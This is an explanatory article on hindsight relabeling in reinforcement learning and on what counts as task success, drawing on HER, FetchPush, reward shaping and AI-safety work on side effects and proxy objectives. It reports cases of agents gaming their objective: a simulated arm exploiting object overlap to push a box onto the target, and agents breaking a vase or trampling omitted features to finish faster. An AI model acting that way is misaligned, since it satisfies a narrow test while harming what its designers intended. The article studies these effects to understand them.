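# Hindsight relabeling and the definition of task success

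## How hindsight relabeling works and what it calls success

Hindsight relabeling is a reinforcement learning technique for training an agent on failed attempts. The training program replaces the goal in the record of an attempt with one that the attempt happened to reach, then recomputes the reward as if that had been the goal from the start. Researchers use the technique mostly in robotics and simulated control, where an untrained agent almost never reaches its goal and so has few successes to learn from. The best-known version is an algorithm usually called HER, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues presented in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) credits the idea of swapping a recorded attempt's goal to earlier work by Kaelbling in 1993.

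### Reinforcement learning with goals

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the position of a block on a table, and chooses an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The environment then changes state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. An episode is one run of steps from a starting state to a cut-off. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. In the Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) experiments, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98.

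Many algorithms use value learning. They estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state, and the policy prefers the action with the highest estimate. To train the estimate, they keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that records the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state for each step. Training draws random batches from this buffer, often long after the policy that produced the steps has changed. An algorithm that can learn from steps another policy produced is called off-policy. HER needs an off-policy algorithm because a relabeled step pairs an action the agent chose for one goal with a different goal.

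In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a state s and a goal g and returns an action, so one neural network can be used for many goals, such as different target positions for a block. Each episode begins with a randomly drawn goal, called the desired goal, which stays fixed until the episode ends.

Andrychowicz and colleagues build HER on a small set of formal parts. Besides the set S of states there is a set G of possible goals, the goal space. Every goal g comes with a success test f_g(s), which equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The reward follows from the test:

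r = −1 if f_g(s′) = 0, and r = 0 if f_g(s′) = 1,

where s′ is the state after the action. The agent thus loses a point for every step that ends away from the goal. Researchers call such a reward sparse, since it reports only success or failure and gives no credit for progress.

A goal can specify the entire state or only part of it. If the state is a point (x, y) and only the x coordinate matters, the goal is a single number and the test checks whether x equals that number. Robotics has many such partial goals. *A tale of two goals* (2025) gives the example of a goal that specifies the position of a robot's centre of mass but not of its limbs.

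The last part is the goal mapping m, a function that takes a state and returns a goal achieved in it. HER asks one thing of it:

f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every state s.

For any state the agent ends up in, m returns a goal that the state already satisfies. In the example of the point, m(x, y) = x. The condition guarantees that every attempt succeeds at some goal, however badly it went for the desired one.

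Andrychowicz and colleagues call this assumption "not very restrictive", but one referee, in the reviews that NeurIPS (2017) published alongside the paper, worried that the method would rarely apply without a great deal of insight into the task. The referee also suspected that much of the method's power came from identifying useful subgoals. If so, designers now use some of the knowledge they once wrote into the reward to choose G and m.

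HER also relies on the fact that the goal influences the agent's actions but not their effects. A block slides the same way whether the robot meant to push it left or right. The recorded states and actions therefore stay accurate under any goal, and HER only needs to recompute the reward.

### From a missed shot to a training example

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce hindsight relabeling with the example of a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the sequence of actions does not score. But one could also conclude that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. In its announcement of the code, OpenAI described this step as deciding to "pretend that we wanted to achieve this goal to begin with".

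The algorithm turns that thought into a loop.

1. Draw a starting state and a desired goal g. Run the policy for a whole episode, with some random noise in its actions so that it explores, and record the states and actions.
2. For each step, compute the reward under g and store the step in the replay buffer together with g.
3. Pick one or more substitute goals from those the episode achieved. The simplest choice is m(s_T), the goal achieved in the final state.
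4. For each substitute goal g′, recompute the reward of the step with the same reward function and store a second copy, with g′ in place of g.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer, original and relabeled steps together, update the networks, and start again.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for choosing substitute goals in the third step: use the episode's final state, random states from anywhere in the episode, random states from later in the episode than the timestep being relabeled, or random states from all of training. Later states from the same episode worked best, with four or eight substitute goals per timestep. Beyond eight, performance fell because timesteps with their original goals had become too rare in the buffer.

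Relabeled copies help because they give actions different estimated values. An agent that never reaches its goal receives −1 at every step, and with a discount factor of 0.98 an endless run of these rewards adds up to −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50. If no recorded step ever reached a goal, every action in every state has the same estimated value, −50, and the policy has no basis for choosing between them. In a relabeled episode, some step does reach the goal. If the state keeps satisfying that goal afterwards, the action that reached it has a value of 0, the action before it −1, and the one before that −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. The estimates now rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. Because the network receives the goal as an input, what it learns about goals the agent has reached can carry over to goals the agent has not reached.

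The bit-flipping experiment isolates this effect. The state is a string of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The program draws a starting string and a target string at random, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the string matches the target. With four bits, a start of 0000 and a target of 1111, the agent might flip the first bit, the second, the first again and then the third. The string passes through 1000, 1100 and 0100 and ends at 0110, and every reward is −1. If 0110 replaces 1111 as the goal, the last step earns 0, and the agent has one clear example of how flipping the third bit takes it from 0100 to the goal.

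An episode in this experiment lasts only as many steps as there are bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that without HER, DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, solved the task only up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 strings. With HER, it easily solved the task up to 50 bits, which allow more than a quadrillion. They argue that better exploration would not have closed this gap, since no agent could search a space of that size.

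In bit-flipping, the goal is a complete state, so m returns the state unchanged and success requires every bit to match. In the robotics tasks that made HER well known, a relabeled success covers only part of the state.

In those tasks, a simulated arm pushes a box across a table, slides a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lifts a box to a point in the air. The value-learning algorithm DDPG solved all three almost perfectly with HER and none without it. HER helped even when every episode had the same desired goal, so training on other goals improved performance on that one. The lifting policy also ran on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials at first and in all five after retraining with noise in its observations.

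### One FetchPush episode

The pushing task has become a standard benchmark under the name FetchPush. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released it in a suite of environments designed for HER and similar algorithms. A robot arm with its gripper locked shut has to push a block to a target position on a table. Each episode lasts two seconds, or 50 steps at 25 steps per second.

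Farama Foundation's *Push*, the documentation page for the FetchPush environment, lists what the agent receives at each step. The observation has 25 numbers, which cover the position and velocity of the gripper and its fingers, and the position, rotation, velocity and spin of the block. The desired goal is the target's three coordinates, and the achieved goal is the block's current three coordinates. FetchPush's goal mapping therefore keeps only the block's position. The test passes if the achieved goal is less than 0.05 metres from the desired goal. The designers chose this distance threshold.

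In an invented episode that follows the environment's starting rules, the block starts at (1.25, 0.70, 0.42) and the target is at (1.45, 0.85, 0.42), with coordinates in metres. The arm pushes the block in roughly the right direction but not far enough. After 50 steps, each with a reward of −1, the block rests at (1.35, 0.72, 0.42), about 16 centimetres from the target.

HER now uses the block's final position as the substitute goal. At step 30, for example, a push moved the block from (1.29, 0.71, 0.42) to (1.31, 0.71, 0.42). The reward for that step changes as follows.

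| Step 30 | Before relabeling | After relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Desired goal | (1.45, 0.85, 0.42) | (1.35, 0.72, 0.42) |
| Achieved goal after the push | (1.31, 0.71, 0.42) | (1.31, 0.71, 0.42) |
| Distance | 0.198 m | 0.041 m |
| Reward | −1 | 0 |

The two copies have the same action and the same 25 numbers in the observation, and differ only in the goal and the reward. Steps at the start of the episode still count as failures after relabeling and keep their reward of −1, because the block is 10 centimetres from the substitute goal. *GCHR* (2025), which proposes a refinement of HER, describes relabeled steps as having positive rewards "by construction". In FetchPush, however, the highest possible reward is 0, and relabeling guarantees it only for the step that reaches the substitute goal.

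If the gripper never touches the block during an attempt, the block's position stays the same throughout, so every substitute goal equals the starting position and every relabeled step earns 0, the reward for success. Andrychowicz and colleagues discard starting conditions in which the desired goal is already satisfied, but their algorithm as printed has no such filter for substitute goals.

Current software uses the same method. The HER module of the open-source library Stable Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer*) draws a new goal from the same episode, replaces the desired goal with it and calls the environment's reward function again. By default it produces four relabeled steps for each original one, so 80 percent of a training batch has goals that the agent was not pursuing at the time. The new goal can even be the one achieved in that same step, in which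 case the reward is 0 whatever the action was.

Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* explains that the reward function receives the achieved goal, the desired goal and a dictionary of further information, which designers may use for reward terms that do not depend on the goal. The dictionary is the only way the interface lets conditions outside the goal affect the reward. Stable Baselines3 passes an empty dictionary for relabeled steps unless the user turns on copying, so designers who rely on such terms need to know about this setting.

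### Four things called success

Papers on relabeling use the word "success" for at least four things, and the invented episode gives a different answer for some of them.

A relabeled success, such as step 30 above, is a training example that counts as successful only because its goal was replaced. It exists inside the replay buffer and has no bearing on whether the robot did as it was told. The field's terms reflect this to varying degrees. The Stable Baselines3 documentation page, *HER*, uses the term "virtual" transitions, and one of the NeurIPS referees contrasted "fake" goals with the "true" one, while *GCHR* describes failed trajectories as becoming successful experiences.

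An episode succeeds at the desired goal if it passes the same test for the goal the agent actually had. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses the term "original goal" only for the goal drawn before the episode. The invented episode failed at that goal, and relabeling does not change that. The result of the test can also change within an episode. A block may slide through the target zone at step 30 and leave it by step 40, so that it passes the test briefly but fails it at the end. FetchPush episodes continue after the block arrives, so the robot has to keep it there.

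Plappert and colleagues calculated the benchmark's success rate from 190 test episodes, run without exploration noise after each round of training, and reported the median over five training runs. The rate excludes relabeled steps. It depends on choices that the test f_g does not specify, most importantly when to apply it. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a bit-flipping episode as successful if the string matched the target at any time step, but in the robot tasks they measured the distance at the end of the episode. They allowed a distance of 7 centimetres for pushing and lifting and 20 centimetres for sliding. One referee asked whether the units of the sliding tolerance were right.

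The intended task is what the designers wanted, including conditions they never wrote down. An incident in the HER paper shows how it can differ from the other three. The physics simulator allowed objects to overlap slightly, and in the pushing task the agent learned to press the box into the table so that the contact forces pushed it out onto the target. This passed the test because the box was in the right place. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not want this behaviour, so they added a penalty for the depth of overlap to eliminate it. They did not object to the trained arm moving the box by a mixture of pushing and rolling, but a designer who wanted to move a full cup would have, because rolling would spill it.

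### The question and three answers to it

In bit-flipping, these senses of success can hardly differ, because the goal is the whole state and the designers want only a match. They can differ in FetchPush, where the goal holds three numbers and the observation holds 25. What the designers care about may lie in the other 22, or in something the observation does not contain at all, such as a scratch on the table. Relabeling produces many successes, and each is judged by the three goal numbers alone. The question is whether training on these examples makes success mean something different for the agent than it did for its designers, or whether any gap between the two existed before relabeling began.

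Few papers on hindsight relabeling directly ask whether it changes the definition of success, but the literature implies three answers. The first is that it doesn't, because the designers fix the success test and the mapping m from states to goals before training, and relabeling changes only the goal attached to a recorded step. The second is that success narrows to what the goal records, because an agent that trains mostly on examples labeled successful using m(s) has no incentive to meet any condition that m leaves out. The third is that relabeling can lose part of the intended task, but a goal representation that keeps the right features of the state would make relabeled successes worth having.

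Recent work on goal representation offers some support for this last answer and some reason to doubt it. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) points out that HER never required goals to be complete states, and argues that the choice of representation determines which goals the agent can be given. It proposes relabeling with whole sets of acceptable states. Methods that learn goal representations assume that a more accurate representation leads to better control, but *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons could not test this assumption because they changed the training procedure and the representation at the same time.

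## The view that relabeling leaves success unchanged

The first of the three answers, that relabeling does not change the definition of success, rests on the claim that relabeled rewards are correct. For a substitute goal, the reward function returns what it would have returned if that had been the agent's goal from the start, so success means the same thing after training as before.

Andrychowicz and colleagues supply the premise of this argument, that goals do not alter the effects of actions, but don't draw the conclusion about success. In the invented FetchPush episode, both copies of step 30 use the same test with different goals. The original copy correctly records that the block was not yet at the target, and the relabeled copy correctly records that the block was within 5 centimetres of where it later came to rest.

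Researchers who built on HER describe it in similar terms. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), which extends relabeling to algorithms that adjust the policy directly, distinguishes the two goals by defining hindsight as the capacity to use information about how far an agent achieved one goal while intending another. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) comes closest to stating the view. It credits relabeling with adding many more positive learning signals while "preserving the semantic meaning of the original task structure", but supports this only by describing the algorithm.

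The premise that goals do not affect what happens next is not true in every environment. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained up to eight robot arms to share a list of poses to reach. In their simulator, an arm that reaches a listed pose freezes for half a second. An arm that moved through an unlisted pose would therefore have stopped there if the pose had been on the list, so a relabeled record is accurate only if the training program accounts for the pause. In most benchmark tasks, goals have no such effect, and each relabeled record stays accurate even if actions have random outcomes. When outcomes are random, however, the choice of which records to relabel can mislead the agent.

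### A four-cell corridor

A small invented example shows which estimates a relabeled attempt changes. A corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, but it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. A step that ends in the goal cell earns 0 and ends the attempt, and every other step earns −1. The agent keeps a table with one estimated value for each combination of cell, action and goal, or 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 entries, all starting at −50, the value of never reaching the goal.

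The desired goal is cell 3, and the agent has three steps, just enough to reach it. It walks left into the wall twice, then moves right and ends in cell 1. The training program goes through the steps from last to first, replacing the entry for each with the reward plus 0.98 times the best value available in the next cell for the same goal.

With cell 3 as the goal, every step gives −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50, so the table doesn't change. With cell 1 as the substitute goal, the final move right reaches the goal, and its entry becomes 0. The entry for walking into the wall becomes −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, since the agent can still reach cell 1 on the next step.

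| Entry for cell 0 | Before the attempt | After the original steps | After the relabeled steps | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, move left | −50 | −50 | −1 | −1 |
| Goal 1, move right | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 3, move left | −50 | −50 | −50 | −2.94 |
| Goal 3, move right | −50 | −50 | −50 | −1.98 |

The relabeled attempt has filled in two entries for goal 1, and both are already correct. The entries for goal 3 are still wrong because the agent has never been to cell 3. The agent has not learned that reaching cell 1 counts as success for goal 3. Relabeling would change the definition of success here only if the program wrote the 0 earned in cell 1 into an entry for goal 3. This cannot happen because HER stores the recomputed reward with the substitute goal.

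If the agent used a table, the same separation would make relabeling useless for goal 3. HER helps with unreached goals because a neural network estimates all the values with shared weights. Learning that a move to the right leads to cell 1 can therefore also raise the estimate for moving right when the goal is cell 3. For this reason, one NeurIPS referee thought HER was mostly meant for continuous goal spaces and expected much less transfer between unrelated, discrete goals.

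Because the network uses the same weights for every goal, training on one goal can also make its estimates for another less accurate. A defender of the first view can call this an estimation error, since the reward for standing in cell 1 with cell 3 as the goal is still −1, and more data for that goal would correct the estimate. This argument supports the correctness of the labels in the buffer, but it doesn't establish what a network learns from them when data is limited.

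### Shaped rewards as the alternative

Designers who do not relabel usually turn to a shaped reward, which gives credit for progress as well as for success. Such rewards can become complicated. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a robot that learned to stack one brick on another using a cost function with five terms that needed careful weighting. They argue that shaped rewards "would often constitute a compromise on the metric we truly care about", by which they mean plain success or failure. If they are right, relabeling avoids a worse distortion of the definition of success, because it makes the original reward usable.

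Their 2017 test replaced the sparse reward in the pushing, sliding and lifting tasks with

r = λ|g − s_object|^p − |g − s′_object|^p,

where s_object and s′_object are the object's positions before and after the action, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. With λ = 0 the agent pays for the distance that remains after each step. With λ = 1 it earns the amount by which the distance shrank. At step 30 of the FetchPush episode, the push brought the block from 21.3 to 19.8 centimetres from the target. With p = 1, the reward for that step would be −0.198 in the first case and +0.015 in the second.

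The agent did not solve any of the three tasks under any version of this reward, with or without HER. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that the negative squared distance (λ = 0, p = 2) performed best. They also tried rescaling the distances to match the range of the sparse reward, clipping large distances, and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object, but none of these changes led to successful training.

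They give two possible reasons. One is the large gap between what the agent optimises and the success condition. If later rewards counted in full, the rewards in the formula with λ = 1 and p = 1 would add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot that brings a block from 25 to 8 centimetres away would then collect 0.17 of a possible 0.25, even though the attempt fails at the experiment's tolerance of 7 centimetres.

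The other reason is that shaped rewards penalize clumsy attempts. An untrained arm often knocks the box the wrong way and loses reward, which it could avoid by leaving the box alone. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all. The sparse reward doesn't have this effect, because the agent receives the same −1 whether the box moves the wrong way or stays put.

Andrychowicz and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple reward shaping that uses no knowledge of the task. They accept that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, but say that finding it may take as much work as programming the behaviour by hand.

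Plappert and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in their 2018 benchmark. They trained DDPG with and without HER, in each case with sparse rewards and with dense rewards, which depend on the remaining distance to the goal at every step. The benchmark covered four tasks with the Fetch arm and four families of tasks with a simulated robotic hand, which had to move its fingertips to target positions or turn a block, an egg or a pen. Training lasted 4.75 million time steps on the Fetch tasks and 38 million on most of the hand tasks.

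All four configurations solved the simplest Fetch task, in which the arm only has to move its gripper to a point. Plappert and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this, because even partly broken programs sometimes learn the task. On the other Fetch tasks and the hand tasks, HER with sparse rewards did best. HER also learned from dense rewards, though less well, and DDPG without HER usually learned better from dense rewards than from sparse ones. The total failure of shaped rewards in 2017 therefore does not hold in general.

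Plappert and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards are easier to estimate because the value network only has to distinguish success from failure, whereas with a dense reward it must approximate a complicated function of distances and rotations. They also think a dense reward biases the policy towards a particular strategy. For example, a hand might do better to grasp an object properly before rotating it, but a reward for every bit of rotation encourages the policy to start rotating immediately.

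This second explanation shows why "Hindsight Experience Replay" counts it as an advantage that the success test specifies only where the object should end up and lets the agent choose how to get it there. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that designers can't engineer a reward for a task if they don't know what acceptable behaviour looks like. With a sparse reward, they don't have to guess. If a designer cares only about the end state, a test of the end state is a complete definition of success, and a shaped reward adds preferences the designer never had. The advantage disappears if the designer also cares about something the goal leaves out.

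### Later comparisons of sparse and dense rewards

Both comparisons came from largely the same group at OpenAI and used the same learning algorithm in closely related simulators. Later work gives mixed support to their finding that sparse rewards work better than shaped ones.

RoboBallet contains the most direct recent test of HER against reward shaping. Lai and colleagues found that HER performed about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, and used HER alone because it was simpler. Their relabeling moves a random selection of the target poses onto the paths the arms took. Matching a shaped reward is a weaker result than the one from 2017, but it still favours relabeling for anyone who would rather not tune a reward. The reward also penalized attempted collisions, so it did not depend only on reaching goals.

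Both approaches can fail on tasks that require a long sequence of dependent actions. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated arm a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four cubes, which takes at least 15 moves in the right order. SAC, a newer value-learning algorithm than DDPG, had a success rate of zero when combined with HER, with either sparse or dense rewards. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) found that the choice of learning algorithm could matter more than the reward. Its agent used contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no reward function, and outperformed SAC with dense rewards, with sparse rewards, and with sparse rewards plus HER.

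The claim that shaped rewards pull an agent away from the real objective has held up better. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-link arm to reach a target. They used no relabeling and ran each of three reward schemes 30 times. One reward depended on distance, one gave +1 for each step inside the target, and one gave −1 per step until the arm arrived and almost stopped. Agents learned fastest with the distance-based reward. They learned slowest with the −1 reward, but it produced the best final policies, which reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, these policies even scored better on the distance-based reward than the agents trained on it.

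Sparsity alone cannot explain that result, because the +1 scheme was also sparse and did not match the −1 scheme. The two schemes also differed in when an episode ended. Vasan and colleagues add that their approach works only if the untrained agent hits the target fairly often by chance. HER was designed for tasks where that doesn't happen.

A driving study gives a sharper example of the gap between shaped rewards and success. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained one agent in a simulator with dense rewards for things like keeping to the lane, and another with only a sparse reward for completing the task. The second agent also learned from the first one's internal model of how the driving world behaves, but did not copy its actions. On unfamiliar overtaking routes, the second agent's success rate was up to 27 times as high, so the first agent succeeded in less than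 4 percent of those attempts. The sparse-reward agent also beat a baseline trained with HER. The sparse reward was therefore the better objective here, but the agent could learn from it only with the help of a model that dense rewards had helped to build.

Two recent robotics papers find that dense rewards help at some point in training, but they differ on how long those rewards stay useful. *AtomicRL* (2026) found that rewards for each completed subtask beat rewards for continuous progress under its own training method. Its explanation is that dense rewards speed up early learning but can later draw the agent towards small local gains, so it gradually reduces their weight. *ERA* (2025) reports that dense rewards improved substantially on a success-only reward in long household tasks, but much less in short manipulation tasks. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement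 Learning* (2026), where an agent learns to reach a target orientation for diffraction measurements, sparse rewards slowed training but led to the same final performance.

Work from 2025 and 2026 thus supports a narrower claim than the one from 2017. A shaped reward can train an agent towards something other than success, and designers can often do without one, but shaped rewards do not fail in general and sometimes help a great deal. Half of the later studies also involve no relabeling. At most, the results show that shaping, the usual alternative to relabeling, has drawbacks. This is a reason to prefer the original reward, but it does not show that relabeling has none.

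### The referee's objection about subgoals

The NeurIPS referee who suspected that HER's power lay in identifying useful subgoals also doubted that the comparison with shaped rewards was fair. In the referee's example, a robot is learning to kick a ball into a goal. To speed up learning, designers would probably have to use HER to teach the robot to reach the ball, then to touch it with its foot, and then to aim. The referee wrote that relabeling used this way doesn't feel very different from potential-based reward shaping, which researchers had already used to guide learning in such stages.

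In potential-based shaping, a special form of shaped reward, designers choose a function Φ that rates how promising each state is. For each step from state s to state s′, they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the original reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the additions leave the best policy unchanged, so designers can in principle use them to reward progress.

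In their rebuttal, Andrychowicz and colleagues agreed that the two methods were connected and pointed to their experiment, in which HER performed much better than reward shaping. The referee replied that this did not answer the question, because the rewards in the experiment were not potential-based. The formula confirms that they were not. With λ = 1 it resembles a potential-based term, but it lacks the discount factor, and it replaced the reward for success, whereas potential-based shaping would have added to it.

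The referee wanted to know which method does better when both get the same subgoals. The published paper kept the original comparison, so it doesn't answer that question. It also doesn't fully support the argument that relabeling avoids a worse distortion. That argument holds against the shaped rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested, but not against potential-based ones.

An experiment in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the referee's suspicion about subgoals. It used a hierarchical agent, which learns several reusable skills and a rule for switching between them. With standard HER, which takes its substitute goals from the object's positions, the agent succeeded in less than 11 percent of attempts at object manipulation, no better than without HER. Adding a second set of goals,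 taken from the gripper's positions, raised success to as much as 90 percent. The choice of subgoals accounted for nearly all of this agent's success, although DDPG had succeeded in 2017 with goals taken from the object's position alone.

Besides adding goals, Romio and colleagues changed the reward and the data. They rewarded the agent partly for bringing the object to its goal and partly for bringing the gripper to the object, in both original and relabeled steps. In the relabeled steps, they also replaced the object's position with one the gripper had reached, which rewarded the agent for moving to where the object could have been. Standard HER changes neither the reward function nor the recorded states, and the claim that its relabeled rewards are true depends on this. Romio and colleagues' version changes both, so its 90 percent success rate is not evidence for that claim.

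## The view that success shrinks to what the goal records

The second view is that relabeled rewards are correct but too narrow, because they cover only the few features of the world that the goal mapping m(s) keeps. Most of the support for this view comes from research on incomplete reward functions, little of which deals with relabeling.

### Why omitted features earn nothing

In HER's general form, the success test f_g(s) may use the whole state. In the robot tasks of 2017 it compares only the achieved goal with the desired one:

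f_g(s) = 1 if |g − m(s)| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where ε is the distance threshold. If two states have the same m(s), they pass or fail together for every goal g, so they earn the same reward. A block that slid into place and a block that tumbled there count equally.

Features that the goal omits can still matter to the agent. FetchPush's goal omits the gripper's position, but a gripper behind the block can start pushing at once, while one in front has to move around the block first. The two states earn the same reward now but lead to different rewards later. If two whole attempts produce the same sequence of achieved goals, however, they earn the same total reward for any desired goal. An omitted feature therefore matters to the agent only if it affects when the block reaches the target.

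Relabeling draws its substitute goals from the same mapping, so both sides of the comparison come from m. Two attempts might move the block along the same path and miss the target, but in one the arm also knocks a vase off the table. After relabeling, the two attempts contain exactly the same successes. HER stores some steps from the vase attempt with the reward for success, even though that attempt failed at the desired goal and did damage.

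### A vase on the table

The indifference becomes harmful when damage saves time. Suppose that a vase stands between the block and the target. The arm can push the block straight ahead, which breaks the vase, or steer around it. The direct route leaves the goal unmet for 10 steps and the careful route for 14, and after that the block stays on the target. With a reward of −1 for each unmet step, 0 afterwards and a discount factor of 0.98, a route with n unmet steps returns

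−(1 + 0.98 + … + 0.98^(n−1)) = −(1 − 0.98^n)/(1 − 0.98).

| Route | Unmet steps | Return | Block on target at the end | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | −9.1 | Yes | Broken |
| Careful | 14 | −12.3 | Yes | Intact |

An agent with accurate value estimates breaks the vase. It would do so even if the careful route took only one extra step, since 11 steps with the goal unmet give a return of about −10.0.

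Both routes pass the success test at the end of the episode, so a benchmark's success rate would count them equally. The agent prefers the direct route because it is faster, and the designers of these environments wanted speed. Plappert and colleagues write in their description of the interface that the achieved goal should ideally match the desired goal "as quickly as possible". Replacing the penalty per step with a single reward of 1 on arrival would not remove the preference, because discounting alone makes the direct route worth 0.82 and the careful one 0.75. If the reward depended only on the final state and were not discounted, the two routes would be worth the same, and the agent would still have no reason to spare the vase.

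The same step count limits the prediction. If the vase stands away from the shortest route, the agent leaves it alone, because a detour to break it would add steps. The agent also has a reason to avoid the broken pieces if they would slow the block down.

### Side effects in earlier work

The example adapts one from Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning. They describe a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, they expect it to knock the vase over. They explain that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", so an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

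Amodei and colleagues accept that designers can penalize hazards they have foreseen, but doubt that anyone can list them all. The same robot might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. They also suggest that side effects are more likely to do harm than good, because the present state of a room may reflect what people want.

Their argument predates HER by a year and concerns objective functions in general. It extends easily to relabeling, because a reward that depends on a block's position is the kind of objective they describe.

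Two later papers link the damage to speed. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), an agent has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way, because its designers overlooked the rug when they built its model of the task. One remedy the paper illustrates is to change the room instead of the agent's policy.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the same conflict. An agent on a grid loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal cell. A box blocks the way, and the agent can either push it down, where it can't be moved back, or take a longer path that pushes it to the side. The agent sees only these rewards. The researchers score it with a hidden performance function, representing the intended task, that also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it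 ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues did not use relabeling. They expected standard agents to do badly on such problems because nothing in those agents addresses the hidden part of the score.

### A theorem about neglected attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result that appears to give the second view a mathematical basis. They describe the world as a list of L attributes and assume the following:

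- A person's utility depends on all L attributes. It is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them, so more of any attribute is better.
- A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are possible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so the attributes compete for limited resources.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i.
- A robot maximizes a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those.

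By their Theorem 1, if the robot's optimization converges to a state s*, then every attribute k that the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible value (s*_k = b_k).

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound in s*. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then be higher than in s*, so the robot would not have stopped there.

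The philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and a state is possible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of 4.25. This is worse for someone who started at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, but slightly better for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4.

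The theorem thus predicts where the omitted attributes end up, but not whether the result is worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls to any chosen level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth objects that these conditions exclude any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Breaking a vase, for example, does only limited harm.

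### Why the theorem does not carry over to HER

In Theorem 1, the robot can always gain by slightly increasing an attribute in the proxy. In FetchPush, however, the sparse reward reaches its maximum of 0 once the block is within 5 centimetres of the target. A state with the block on the target and the vase intact already earns that maximum, so the robot has no incentive to push the vase's condition towards its lower bound. The proof therefore fails at the step where the robot trades an omitted attribute for a better proxy score.

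The assumption about resources is also a poor fit. The theorem assumes that preserving an omitted attribute always reduces the proxy's value, but a vase can stand on the table while the block rests on its target. Dense rewards fit the assumption about the proxy better, because they keep rising until the block is exactly on target, but the assumption about resources is still a poor fit.

The theorem still does not apply with early arrival as the attribute in the proxy, even though the return rises strictly as the block arrives sooner. The theorem would require any reduction in care to make the block arrive sooner, which stops being true once the arm is on the shortest route. It also assumes continuous quantities, but arrival times come in whole steps.

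An agent that has learned the best policy for this reward will still sacrifice an omitted feature wherever doing so gets the block to the target at least one step sooner. This narrower claim follows from the formula for the return, without the theorem. It is closer to Stuart Russell's informal remark, quoted by Neth, that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Russell's "often" fits HER better than the theorem's claim about every omitted attribute.

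### Proxies that leave nothing out

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that mentioning every attribute, a natural response to the theorem, may not be enough. They study proxies that increase with everything people care about but trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some proxies of this kind, the highest-scoring outcome is the largest possible number of meals and no customer satisfaction.

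Their theorem applies when the set of possible attribute values is bounded. It concerns the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. A proxy that includes every attribute and still drives human value down to η or below exists if and only if people rate some state on the frontier at η or below. This suggests that adding the vase to the objective would not be enough, because the designers would also have to decide how many steps of delay an intact vase is worth.

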